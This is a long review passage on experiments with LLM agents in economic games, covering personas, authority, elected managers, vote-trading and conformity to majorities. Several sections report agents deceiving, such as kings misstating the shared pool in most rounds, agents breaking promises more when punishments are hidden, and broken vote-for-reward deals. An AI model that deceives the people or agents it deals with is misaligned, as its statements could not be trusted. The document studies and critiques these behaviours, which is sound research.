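A persona can also have the opposite of its intended effect. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs given as penalties in a criminal interrogation. Each agent's persona was one line, "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish." The researchers multiplied all the penalties by a constant between 0.01 and 1,000, which leaves the incentives unchanged.

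The table shows how many percentage points more often agents cooperated when given the cooperative persona than when given the selfish one. A negative number means that agents given the selfish persona cooperated more.

| Model | No penalty above 1 | Larger penalties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 (not clearly different from zero) |
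| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +58 | +68 |

Across all payoff scales, Qwen3 cooperated 7% of the time when told it was cooperative and 80% of the time when told it was selfish. Han and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the game's story makes "cooperative" ambiguous. A suspect can cooperate with a partner in crime by staying silent, or with the interrogator by betraying the partner. If Qwen3 and Grok took the word to mean cooperating with the interrogator, they were following their personas, and the study scored their choices backwards.

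The ambiguity doesn't explain why Claude and Gemini 3.5 reversed only when the penalties were small, since the story was the same at every scale. The researchers suggest that the fixed parts of the prompt, including the persona, may influence the models more when the penalties are tiny, but they didn't test this. They did find that writing the penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed Gemini 3.5's cooperation by only about one point.

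A translation problem may have contributed to the reversals. The Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the agents to maximise a reward. A selfish agent that took this literally would choose Option B to get the larger number, and the study would count that as cooperation. The problem can't fully explain the reversals, because two of the five languages can account for at most 40 points of an average gap, and Qwen3's average gap was 73 points.

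The study also did not test agents without a persona. It therefore shows how cooperation differed between the two personas, but not whether "selfish" raised cooperation above a model's usual level or "cooperative" lowered it.

### Split-or-steal and bargaining

Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, used much fuller personas, with names, ages and life stories. One was a car salesman used to earning more from a deal than the customer does, and another was a student who refuses to exploit anyone. Four small models played the 20 characters. Each character played a 15-round prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4.1 mini, which had no persona, and the two players chatted in Portuguese before each choice.

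Both players split in about 74% of rounds. Two of the models, Phi-4 and Ministral 3B, split in every round of most sessions, whichever character they were playing. The two Gemma models varied more. The self-interested characters stole more often than the trusting ones, as their descriptions suggest, but the group labelled "analytical" was the least cooperative. It contained only two characters, a detached rationalist and a gambler, so the result may not apply to analytical personas in general. The groups were also rather loose, since the "principled" group included a student who always wants to be ahead as well as a teacher who keeps her word.

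Each model played each character only once at each of two temperatures (settings that control how random a model's output is), and there was no session without a persona. The partner's behaviour wasn't fixed, so a character's result also depends on how GPT-4.1 mini happened to respond. The clearest finding is that a model's own tendency can outweigh a detailed persona.

In bargaining, personas had a much larger effect. Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, ran 1,737 negotiations between a seller whose goods cost 40 to produce and a buyer willing to pay up to 60. The seller won if the price was above 50, and the buyer won if it was below. The six models all date from 2024, so the numbers are out of date, but the study included agents without a persona for comparison.

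| Persona | Seller wins | Average price as seller | Buyer wins | Average price as buyer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competitive | 65% | 56.0 | 63% | 46.4 |
| Cunning | 64% | 55.1 | 62% | 47.0 |
| Selfish | 51% | 51.6 | 55% | 49.0 |
| Desperate | 44% | 47.5 | 61% | 46.7 |
| None | 33% | 47.5 | 48% | 51.0 |
| Cooperative | 16% | 43.9 | 42% | 52.4 |
| Altruistic | 15% | 43.6 | 44% | 52.3 |

The desperate persona got buyers a lower price but made no difference to the average price that sellers got. The prompt wording may explain this, because in the paper's example the desperate seller's prompt includes an instruction that only suits a buyer, to "beg and plead to lower the ZUP you have to spend" (ZUP is the game's currency). The result therefore doesn't establish that pleading works better for buyers. A persona that several roles share has to make sense for each of them.

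The personas in this study were close to instructions. The competitive agent was told to push aggressively and spend as little as possible, so its success shows that the models could carry out a tactic, not that a competitive character leads an agent to choose one. This may partly explain why the effects were so much larger than in split-or-steal.

### Evidence from newer models

The experiment that varied both personas and payoffs used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, all released by 2024. Current models may weigh a persona against payoffs differently. Tewolde and colleagues' results suggest that newer models follow payoffs closely when the prompt asks them to and assigns no persona, but their experiment didn't test whether a competing persona would change this.

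*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) compares several persona formats in the prisoner's dilemma on GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, both against fixed opponents and between two agents that share a format. It tests whether the way a persona is written matters, but not whether a persona can override visible payoffs. Much stronger models have since come out, and anyone who plans to use one should first test whether personas override visible payoffs on that model.

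The test needn't cost much. For 2,000 ten-round games per model, Han and colleagues paid between $4 and $67.

### Separating the label, the persona and the goal

In most of these studies, the text that described an agent's character also affected its goal. The same is true of *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), where the base "persona" is a strategic participant "focused on maximizing your long-term payoff." A designer can find out which part of the text matters by writing the parts separately and switching each one on and off.

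| Part of the prompt | When present | When absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role label | "You are the factory owner." | "You are Player 1." |
| Persona | "You grew up beside the river and love it." | No description |
| Goal | "Choose the action that earns you the most points." | No stated goal |

This makes eight versions of the prompt. The agent should have the same powers, information and payoffs in all of them, and at least some runs should use neutral names for the actions so that the names don't reveal the role.

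The most informative comparison is between agents given both the goal and the persona and agents given only the goal. Suppose the game rewards the owner for polluting. If agents with only the goal pollute but agents with both keep the river clean, the persona is overriding an explicit instruction. If the persona changes behaviour only when no goal is stated, it is probably supplying one. That effect is much weaker, and a designer who wants agents to follow their payoffs can remove it by stating the goal in one sentence.

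In some scenarios, the persona and the payoffs should favor the same action. An agent that pollutes even when clean production earns more isn't following its payoffs, as the drop in Qwen2.5 32B's equilibrium rate showed.

Each persona also needs several wordings. Two hundred runs with one wording give a precise estimate for that wording alone, while ten wordings with 20 runs each show whether the effect belongs to the character or to a phrase. The analysis should treat the wordings as a sample and report the spread between them. (Similar checks apply to the rest of the prompt.)

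### Confirming the direction

Before relying on a persona, the designer should check that it changes behaviour in the intended way, compared with agents that have no persona. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a thorough test. It uses 24 personas that state what an agent cares about, such as its own payoff, equality or the environment, and a control without one. It then infers each agent's priorities from its choices and compares them with the intended ones. Some personas include a preference for a larger gap between the agent's own payoff and other people's, so the test also covers preferences that a helpful model might not adopt.

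An easier check is to question the agents before the game. In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) gave agents personas based on the Myers-Briggs personality types and asked them questions with two possible answers each. On the questions that distinguish "thinking" from "feeling" types, the agents' answers fitted their personas 95.6% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma that followed, the feeling types cooperated 76.4% of the time and the thinking types 21.7%. In this case, the answers correctly predicted which type would cooperate more. But Qiu chose the model, Llama 3.2 3B, after finding that some other models exaggerated the personality stereotypes and others understated them, so the gap may be larger or smaller in other models.

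Asking an agent questions is no substitute for checking its choices. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) changed traits such as altruism in Qwen2.5 7B by adjusting the model's internal activity instead of its prompt. It found that the model's statements and choices could diverge, so an agent may sound generous and still keep the money.

If the agents stand in for people, the mix of personas should also match the population. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) builds its personas from the measured social preferences of people who had played the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or continue it for a chance at a better joint result. The study compares agents given these personas with unprompted ones. Without such measurements, a researcher who invents a few "selfish" and "generous" characters has no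 basis for deciding how many of each to include.

The check should use the same model, language, story and payoff scale as the main experiment, because Han and colleagues' reversals depended on the model and the scale. When a persona has the opposite of its intended effect, the designer can ask the agent what each option does to its partner and whom it thinks it is cooperating with. In the interrogation game, replacing "You are cooperative" with "You want your partner to get a low penalty too" would remove the ambiguity, and a small second test would show whether the ambiguity had caused the problem.

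## Giving one agent authority over others

A designer can describe an agent's authority in the prompt or build it into the rules. An agent described as a guard can only talk to the others unless the rules also give it a means of enforcement, such as deducting their tokens. An agent with that ability has power whatever its title in the prompt.

### The prison simulation

In *I Want to Break Free!*, Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024) established authority through description alone. Their scenario, based on the Stanford prison study, had one agent as a guard and one as a prisoner. The guard's goal was to keep control and avoid insubordination. The prisoner wanted either an extra hour in the yard or the guard's help to escape. The guard spoke first and last, sending ten messages to the prisoner's nine.

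The researchers built the prompts from interchangeable parts:

| Part of the prompt | Versions | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personas | None, or an abusive or respectful guard with a rebellious or peaceful prisoner | 5 |
| Prisoner's goal | Yard time or escape | 2 |
| Research notice | Absent, or a statement that researchers are replicating the Stanford study and may stop it | 2 |
| Risk warning | Absent, or a statement that the conversation may become abusive | 2 |

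This gives 40 conditions. With ten runs of each on five models, there were 2,000 conversations.

Mixtral failed in 72.75% of its runs and Mistral in 90.5%, often because an agent swapped roles or wrote both sides of the conversation, so the researchers dropped both models. Orca2 failed in 37% of runs, Llama3 in 13.25% and Command-r in 1.5%. A harness can catch much of this by rejecting any message that contains lines for the other speaker. A study that does this should report the rejections by condition, because a comparison can be biased if runs fail more often in one condition than another.

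The table gives the results for the remaining models, leaving out failed runs.

| Model | Prisoner won yard time | Prisoner won escape | Prisoner with escape goal never tried |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3 | 65.29% | 3.38% | 90.9% |
| Command-r | 50.5% | 5% | 68.1% |
| Orca2 | 23% | 6.5% | 47.9% |

Llama3 prisoners tried to persuade the guard to let them escape in only about 9% of conversations, and more than a third of those attempts worked. The low escape rates therefore don't show that the guards were strict. Persuasion studies should report the number of attempts alongside the success rate.

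Campedelli and colleagues also used software to score each message for toxicity. An abusive guard persona raised the share of toxic messages by about 25 percentage points, and a respectful one lowered it by about 12. Hostility also appeared when neither agent had a persona, which they attribute to the roles. But the guard's goal mentioned rebellions, and no condition put two agents of equal rank in the same prison, so the setting, the goal or the difference in rank could have produced the hostility.

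The models are long out of date, but the study is still a useful example of how little authority a title alone gives an agent, since nothing happened to a prisoner who ignored an order.

### Power without the title

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one agent power through the rules of a game. Four agents share a pool of $120. The game lasts up to 12 rounds. In each round, an agent can take up to $30, and whatever remains doubles, to at most $120. The pool collapses if less than $12 remains. An agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves behind. In one version, three agents are peasants and the fourth is a king, who moves last, sees what the others took and can take everything left.

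Taking everything is a bad strategy even for a selfish king. If each of the four agents takes $15, the remaining $60 grows back to $120 and each agent earns 5 + 15 = 20 per round, or 240 over the game. A king who instead takes the remaining $75 in the first round earns 25, and the game ends.

When the agents were equals, five of the six models in the main comparison kept the pool from collapsing for all 12 rounds in every run. With a king, GPT-4o still succeeded in every run and o3 succeeded in 40% of runs, but GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and o4-mini never did. Poor arithmetic probably doesn't explain the failures, because in a separate test every model chose the sustainable strategy over immediate maximum extraction at least 92% of the time. The king wasn't always solely to blame, since o4-mini's peasants also took more than a sustainable share in every round.

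Borah then replaced "king" and "peasant" with "Agent D" and "Agent A" for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o still sustained the pool and GPT-4o-mini still emptied it almost at once, so the titles didn't cause the difference between the models. The prison simulation did not include a similar test with neutral names.

### The Hierarchical Game

The managers in Seyedin and colleagues' token game, published in August 2026 as the Hierarchical Game, can punish and reward but can't take tokens for themselves. The researchers added these institutions to the basic public goods game:

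- **A manager.** One of the five agents holds the ten punishment tokens and ten reward tokens each round, and every token it spends also costs it one.
- **A salary.** The manager receives nothing extra, receives 5 tokens per round or pays 3.
- **Elections.** Every five rounds, the manager defends its record, candidates give speeches and each agent casts one vote. The candidate with the most votes wins. In other versions the manager is permanent or the job rotates.
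- **Messages.** Before contributing, an agent can send one message to everybody and one private message to a single agent.

The six models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus. Every agent was prompted to maximise its own earnings. Each set-up in the table below is one combination of models and rules, and each run lasted 20 rounds.

| What the experiment varied | Group | Manager | Messages | Set-ups |
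| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | One model | None | None | 6 |
| Message channels | One model | None | None, public, private or both | 24 |
| Type of manager | One model | Fixed, elected or rotating | Both | 18 |
| Manager's pay | One model | Elected | Both | 12 |
| Who sees punishments | One model | Elected | Both | 8 |
| Whether the others are said to be human or AI | One model | Elected | Both | 24 |
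| The same statement, for Qwen and Grok | One model | Elected | Both | 4 |
| Which five models play | Five models | Elected | Both | 6 |
| Whether agents see model names | Five models | Elected | Both | 6 |
| Removing the manager | Five models, or four Claudes and a Qwen | None | Both | 7 |
| Majority and minority | Three agents on one model, two on another | Elected | Both | 15 |
| Manager's model | Manager on one model, four workers on another | Fixed | Both | 6 |

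### How many free-riders a manager can deter

An agent that withholds all 20 tokens gains 20 × 0.68 = 13.6. Each punishment token removes 3, so deterring one free-rider takes five tokens, which remove 15 (four would remove only 12), and a budget of ten is enough to deter two.

| Workers withholding everything | Punishment tokens available for each | Loss for each | Net gain from withholding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
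| 1 | 10 | 30 | −16.4 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | −1.4 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 10 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6.1 |

If everyone is contributing, the manager can easily make it unprofitable for one worker to stop, but the punishment budget is too small to make withholding unprofitable for all four workers when they are all doing it. The same rules can therefore support a cooperative group or a selfish one, and messages may help a group move from one to the other. The manager could also use the reward budget, by threatening two workers with five punishment tokens each and promising the other two five reward tokens each, which would give all four a reason to contribute.

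Punishing can also be worthwhile for the manager. If it spends 5 tokens punishing a worker who then contributes 20 tokens in the next round, the manager's share of that contribution is 6.4 tokens. It can't recover what it spends in the last round, because no round follows. The published prompt text about the manager's powers doesn't mention that spending tokens reduces the manager's own earnings, so the agents may have treated punishment as free.

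In this game, contributions are a better measure of cooperation than total earnings, because rewards can raise earnings even if nobody contributes. Each token a manager spends on rewards becomes three, so a manager that spends all ten adds a net 20 tokens to the group's earnings.

### Separating the manager from the messages

Under a manager, Qwen's cooperation rate rose from 0% to between 56% and 76%, and Grok's rose from 16% to 100%, but in both cases only the managed groups could talk. Seyedin and colleagues' experiment on message channels shows the effect of talking without a manager. The table gives cooperation rates, with the average contribution out of 20 in brackets.

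| Model | No messages | Private only | Public only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% (10.0) | 100% (16.6) | 100% (20.0) | 100% (19.9) |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% (9.95) | 100% (10.0) | 100% (12.4) | 100% (10.0) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% (9.7) | 98% (13.5) | 100% (15.1) | 100% (15.1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.5% (5.6) | 31.5% (3.3) | 99.5% (15.0) | 93% (18.5) |
| Grok 3 | 4.5% (0.4) | 77.5% (12.2) | 95% (19.0) | 95% (19.0) |
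| Qwen Plus | 0% (0) | 15.5% (1.2) | 55.5% (5.3) | 62% (5.7) |
| Average | 59% (5.9) | 70% (9.5) | 92% (14.5) | 92% (14.7) |

Compared with groups that could already use both channels, having a manager raised Grok's cooperation rate by only 5 percentage points. For Qwen, the change was somewhere between a loss of 6 points and a gain of 14. These rates count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so GPT-4o's groups scored 100% with both channels while giving half of what they had.

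Fear of punishment can't fully explain Grok's 100% either, because one of the five agents in that figure is the manager, which nobody could punish. In the experiment that paired managers and workers from different models, the results list no punishments or rewards, yet workers in all six pairings cooperated at least 91% of the time. Perhaps the possibility of punishment or the messages were enough to make them cooperate.

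The study's best evidence that having a manager helps comes from the groups of five different models. The comparison is fairer there because these groups had both channels whether or not they had a manager. With an elected manager, every group cooperated 99% to 100% of the time. Without one, the group that excluded Qwen barely changed, and the five that included it fell to between 80.5% and 90%.

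Whether a group without a manager can contain a defector seems to depend on which other models are in it. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that such a group can contain one defector but not two, because four Claude agents and one Qwen agent cooperated 99.5% of the time. But the mix without Grok also included only one of the two defecting models, and its cooperation rate fell to 85.5%.

They also argue that the workers' model matters more for the cooperation rate than the manager's. Qwen workers cooperated 91% to 95% of the time under Claude, Grok or GPT-4o. The manager made more difference to how much workers gave, since Claude workers gave 19.9 tokens under Grok and only 10 under Qwen. It is hard to tell whether Qwen workers cooperated more often under other models than under their own, because all-Qwen groups cooperated at most 76% of the time in the experiment on manager types but 88.5%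 or more in the one that added a sentence about whether the other players were human.

That sentence made little difference to the other five models, which cooperated at least 96% of the time whatever it said. Showing the model names also changed nothing in the mixed groups. Neither result shows that the other players' identity has no effect on cooperation, because with a manager and messages, cooperation was already so high that it could hardly increase. The high rate could also hide differences in how much agents gave.

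To measure what a manager adds, a designer needs four conditions:

| | No messages | Messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No manager | Baseline | Effect of talking |
| Manager | Effect of the manager | Effect of both together |

Seyedin and colleagues ran the top row but not the managed group without messages. A fifth condition could give every agent a few punishment tokens, to test whether it matters that one agent holds them all. In a version of this in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents choose each round whether to join a group whose members can punish one another at the same cost of one token for three. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), punishment by peers raised people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered those of language-model agents by 0.25 to 2.32. The agents often punished the wrong players, including conspicuous contributors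 in the first round. Letting only one agent punish might avoid some of these mistakes, but the two games differ too much to compare directly.

### Why private messages did less

Public messages raised the average cooperation rate from 59% to 92%, while private messages alone raised it to only 70%. Gemini cooperated less with private messages than with none. Seyedin and colleagues suggest that private channels encourage side deals and promises that nobody can enforce, whereas public messages establish norms.

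A simpler explanation is that a private message reaches only one agent while a public one reaches all four others, so private messages are a slow way to coordinate five players. A designer could test this by letting agents send private messages to everybody in the same round. If cooperation stayed low, privacy itself would be the more likely cause.

### Salaries and vote-trading

Paying the manager 5 tokens per round made private deals more common. The table gives deal offers per 100 agent-rounds, where one agent-round is one agent playing one round.

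| Model | No salary | Salary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Seyedin and colleagues describe this as pay activating politics, in that agents began to offer favours for votes. Three models started making deals and two made more of them. The researchers defined this category as trading votes for rewards, but it seems to include messages unrelated to votes. In the paper's examples of deal offers, Qwen proposes that both agents contribute 10 tokens and Gemini proposes high contributions. The researchers also hadn't yet checked the sorting against human judgment. Some of the increase could therefore be ordinary coordination.

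Agents kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace from offer to vote to reward. Voters broke 39% and managers broke 33%. An agent that sells its vote has little protection, because the manager can keep the reward after winning. A designer interested in trust could have the harness enforce some deals and see whether agents then make more of them.

### Elections that rarely replace anyone

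Groups whose agents all ran on the same model never replaced their manager in 27 elections. Groups that mixed models replaced theirs in 4 of 48, and each time the job passed between Claude and Grok. According to Seyedin and colleagues, challengers split the opposition vote, and elections failed to correct poor leadership.

But mixed groups with an elected manager cooperated almost all the time, so voters may have had little reason to change managers. Testing whether elections remove bad managers requires a bad manager, such as a scripted one that punishes contributors. Re-electing such a manager would be much stronger evidence of a failure.

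Elections did better in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026). In most of the simulations, eight agents harvested a shared resource for up to six cycles. Candidates proposed policies, the others voted, and the winner guided the discussion but couldn't punish anyone. Groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total and survived 128.6% longer than groups without a leader.

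The candidates had personas ranging from altruistic to competitive, and voters mostly preferred those who cared about the group. These personas also confound the comparison with leaderless groups, which contained only neutral agents. Four of the eight agents in each elected-leader group had these personas, and an altruistic candidate harvests less even if it loses the election.

Groups with elected leaders also harvested 16.7% more in total, on average, than groups with fixed leaders. That average includes fixed competitive leaders, whose groups usually collapsed at once. In the GPT-4o runs where the prompt encouraged honesty, groups under a fixed leader who cared about everyone's reward harvested 221 units, compared with 179 for groups with elections. Elections seem to help mainly by keeping groups from getting stuck with a bad leader.

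### Who sees the punishments

Seyedin and colleagues also varied what agents learned about the manager's punishments. In the transparent condition, everyone saw who had lost tokens and why. In the hidden condition, only the punished agent saw this information. In the anonymous condition, the punished agent saw the loss but not its source or the reason.

The table gives the percentage of messages that the researchers counted as deceptive, meaning that the agent's contribution differed from what it had said by more than 5 tokens or 25%. The paper's text gives no figure for the hidden condition for two of the models.

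| Model | Transparent | Hidden | Anonymous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | – | 2.4 |
| Grok 3 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.2 | 11.3 | 7.3 |
| Qwen Plus | 21.4 | – | 21.7 |

The manager saw every worker's contribution in all three conditions, and only the manager's own actions became less visible. Workers may have broken more promises because they couldn't see what happened to others who did. The paper instead interprets the increases as agents cheating when nobody is watching.

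The scoring of vague statements is another reason for doubt. The researchers scored general support for high contributions as a promise of 17.5 tokens, so an agent that praised cooperation and gave its usual 10 would count as deceptive. A change of 2 percentage points could therefore come from agents talking more warmly about cooperation. Counting only promises that name a number would remove this problem.

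Results from newer models give little reason to expect that transparency generally helps. Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, ran 4,320 public goods games with GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each agent received 10 points per round for 15 rounds, and one agent, the leader, could fine the others. In some games, agents could offer the leader private payments. The leader could accept a payment and still fine the agent who had made it.

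Luna leaders were lenient with free-riders who paid. When told only to maximise their own earnings, they fined free-riders an average of 7.7 points without an offer and 1.8 with one. As in the Hierarchical Game, a fine deters free-riding only if it exceeds the gain from withholding. Withholding 10 points gained an agent 7, 5 or 3, depending on the version of the game, so the average fine was large enough to deter free-riding without an offer but not with one. When leaders were told to put the group's earnings first, the average fines fell to 2.3 without an offer and 0.7 with one, both too small to deter free-riding.

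Haiku agents rarely offered payments. Allowing payments still reduced earnings in groups whose leader pursued only its own payoff, because fines rose and contributions fell. Fining cost the leader nothing in this game, which may have encouraged it to fine too often.

Baltaji and Varshney then added a scripted agent that never contributed and offered the leader one point each round. Showing everyone the past contributions, offers and fines reduced the group's earnings by 4.5% to 15.2% in five of the six combinations of model and leader's goal. Without the scripted agent, disclosure lowered earnings by 7.3% with self-interested Luna leaders, raised them by 9.1% with Haiku leaders who put the group first, and made no clear difference in the other four combinations.

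These results are compatible with the deception rates in the Hierarchical Game, since earnings and broken promises are different outcomes. They show that making enforcement visible can also make its failures visible. Baltaji and Varshney disclosed everything at once, so it remains unclear whether agents reacted to the free-rider or to the leader's leniency. Disclosing contributions and fines in separate conditions would distinguish the two.

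### Is honesty a response to the rules?

Seyedin and colleagues conclude that the models' honesty is "more like a strategic equilibrium than a fixed trait." On this view, agents tell the truth only while the rules make honesty worthwhile.

The strongest support comes from a version of Borah's game in which the king announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose. GPT-4o misstated the size in all 40 rounds, although in a different game it broke at most 2.4% of its promises under the three visibility conditions. Across six models, kings gave a false figure in 93.9% of rounds. The same model can therefore be honest in one role and dishonest in another. However, the rules allowed the king to announce a false number, which a model could take as encouragement to lie.

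*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) measured how permission to lie affected agents in a sustainability game. The agents misstated their next move 44% of the time without permission and 65% of the time with it.

Other results look more like stable differences between models. DeepSeek's deception rate was zero under all three visibility conditions, and Qwen's was about 21% whether punishments were transparent or anonymous. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), overall lying rates differed by less than 3.3 percentage points between groups of three agents and groups of five. Most of the models in that study also broke promises without recognising it. This is hard to reconcile with a calculated decision to lie, although a model could still have learned a habit that happens to benefit it.

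The vote-trading results don't settle the question, because offering a deal is dishonest only if the agent means to break it. The evidence as a whole supports a weaker claim than Seyedin and colleagues make. Models differ in how readily they deceive, and rules and roles can change how often they do it, sometimes greatly. We don't yet know whether they deceive because they benefit from it.

A direct test would change only the profit from breaking a promise. In the Hierarchical Game, an agent that withholds 20 tokens gains 13.6 tokens when the multiplier is 1.6, but would gain only 4 if the multiplier were raised to 4. If agents are honest for strategic reasons, those that promise to give everything should keep that promise more often under the higher multiplier. If the rate of broken promises stays the same, a habit of the model is the better explanation.

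## Testing whether agents defer to majorities, experts and superiors

The managers in the token games could punish the agents under them. An agent may also go along with a majority, or with an agent the prompt calls an expert, even when they can't punish it. Whether this is deference depends on how strong the others' answers are as evidence. If seven agents solve an equation separately and all get 12, an agent that got 14 has good reason to change its answer.

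### Separating deference from reasonable updating

The usual test has three steps:

1. Ask the agent each question alone, and keep only the questions it answers correctly.
2. Ask each of these again in a fresh context, along with a wrong answer attributed to a peer.
3. Repeat the second step with the same wrong answer, changing only how many peers give it or how the prompt describes them.

The experimenter usually scripts the peers' answers and should leave out any reasons, so that the agent doesn't change its answer because of a good argument.

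The conformity rate is the share of an agent's initially correct answers that it abandons for the majority's wrong answer. If an agent solves 80 of 100 questions alone, then switches to the majority's wrong answer on 24 of those 80, its conformity rate is 24 ÷ 80, or 30%. The 20 questions it got wrong alone don't count, because agreeing with the majority on those might only mean it made the same mistake.

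If the agent also switches to some other wrong answer on 6 questions, a study that counts every new error will report a rate of 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5%. Some agents change their answers even when nobody has disagreed with them. Asking the 80 questions a second time without peers shows how often this happens.

A peer's standing can also be evidence that its answer is right. A chemist's answer to a chemistry question deserves extra weight, so an agent that follows a chemist more than a stranger may be acting reasonably. To isolate deference, the designer can use a title unrelated to the task, or give every peer the same record of right and wrong answers and change only the title.

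### BenchForm

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. An agent answers each question alone, and then again after six scripted peers have answered. In two of the four group protocols, the agent also sees five earlier rounds of discussion but is not told which answers were right.

The table covers four of the models. The Correct Guidance row shows the percentage of its wrong answers that each model corrected, and the other rows show the percentage of its right answers that it abandoned.

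| Protocol | Peers' earlier answers | Peers' answer now | Llama3 70B | Qwen2 72B | GPT-4o | Llama3.1 405B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct Guidance | None | Right | 35.9 | 56.1 | 53.0 | 29.0 |
| Wrong Guidance | None | Wrong | 14.7 | 28.9 | 24.4 | 10.0 |
| Trust | Right | Wrong | 44.4 | 30.5 | 37.9 | 15.3 |
| Doubt | Wrong | Right | 69.9 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 43.2 |

Weng and colleagues call all of these figures "conformity rates", but the majority is wrong only in the Wrong Guidance and Trust rows. In the Doubt protocol, the peers now give the right answer, so an agent that abandons that answer disagrees with the group.

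In the study's test of majority size, Llama3 70B's Doubt rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the majority shrank from six peers to three. This rate is how often Llama3 rejected a right answer that the majority supported. The peers who left the majority now gave a wrong answer, but they had been given right answers in the earlier rounds. Either the smaller majority or these peers' better record could have caused the fall.

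Weng and colleagues report that the first dissenter reduced conformity the most, as Asch found with people. Qwen2 72B's conformity rate instead rose from 30.0% to 39.9% when one peer dissented. They describe this as a Trust result, but 30.0% is Qwen2's Doubt rate in their tables, so it is unclear which protocol produced the rise.

BenchForm also counts any wrong answer as conformity, so a model that tends to oppose the group can still be scored as conforming. Llama3.1 70B tended to oppose the group. It answered 64.1% of questions correctly when alone, 45.4% when its peers were all right and 73.7% when they were all wrong, yet its conformity rate under a wrong majority was 9.2%.

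The researchers also asked two models to explain answers that the group seemed to have influenced. Llama3 70B acknowledged the influence in 160 of 254 cases and Qwen2 72B in only 7 of 260, so an agent's explanation is a poor test of deference. Asking the models to double-check their answers lowered Llama3's Trust rate from 44.4% to 22.8% but raised Qwen2's from 30.5% to 45.0%.

### How many dissenters it takes

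These models date from 2024. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, September 2026) reports a cleaner test on 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The test had no earlier rounds and counted only switches to the wrong answer the majority gave. When seven peers agreed, the average conformity rate was 13.3%, or 6.7% if the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer. Both rates are well below the roughly one-third that Asch found.

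They then had some of the seven peers give the right answer instead. The table shows conformity rates without reasoning.

| Model size | No peer right | One | Two | Three | Four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3–4 billion parameters | 27.8% | 29.2% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 3.5% |
| 7–14 billion | 10.4% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| 27–72 billion | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

One correct peer made no clear difference to average conformity. The large models conformed slightly less with each additional correct peer, but the others mostly kept giving the wrong answer until the two sides were nearly equal in number. This looks more like counting votes than like the response of Asch's students, who seem to have felt less pressure to conform when they had a single ally.

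Model size affected conformity partly because larger models could solve more of the questions. Each model conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for other models, so a designer comparing two models should match the questions for difficulty. Otherwise, the weaker model may look more deferential only because it was less confident in its answers.

### Credentials and shared standing

Soffer and colleagues also labelled the peers as having or lacking a safety credential. One version described them as "safety-aligned" or "unaligned" systems, and another as safety-audited or unaudited agents. The researchers separately varied whether the answering agent was told that it had the credential, that it lacked it, or nothing about its own status. The table averages the two versions. Without any labels, the rate was 13.3%.

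| Wrong majority | Correct dissenter | Agent has credential | Agent's standing unstated | Agent lacks credential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has credential | None | 23.5% | 19.6% | 18.9% |
| Has credential | One without credential | 35.8% | 28.6% | 23.8% |
| Lacks credential | None | 2.9% | 6.2% | 11.8% |
| Lacks credential | One with credential | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.4% |

The middle column shows the effect of the peers' credential alone, because the agent has no standing of its own. Agents followed a credentialed majority about three times as often as an uncredentialed one. Conformity rose further when the agent shared the majority's standing, but when neither had a credential, agents still conformed slightly less than in the unlabelled test.

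Agents became more likely to follow a credentialed majority when a dissenter without the credential gave the correct answer, even though the agents had reached that same answer alone. Perhaps the contrast drew their attention to the majority's credential.

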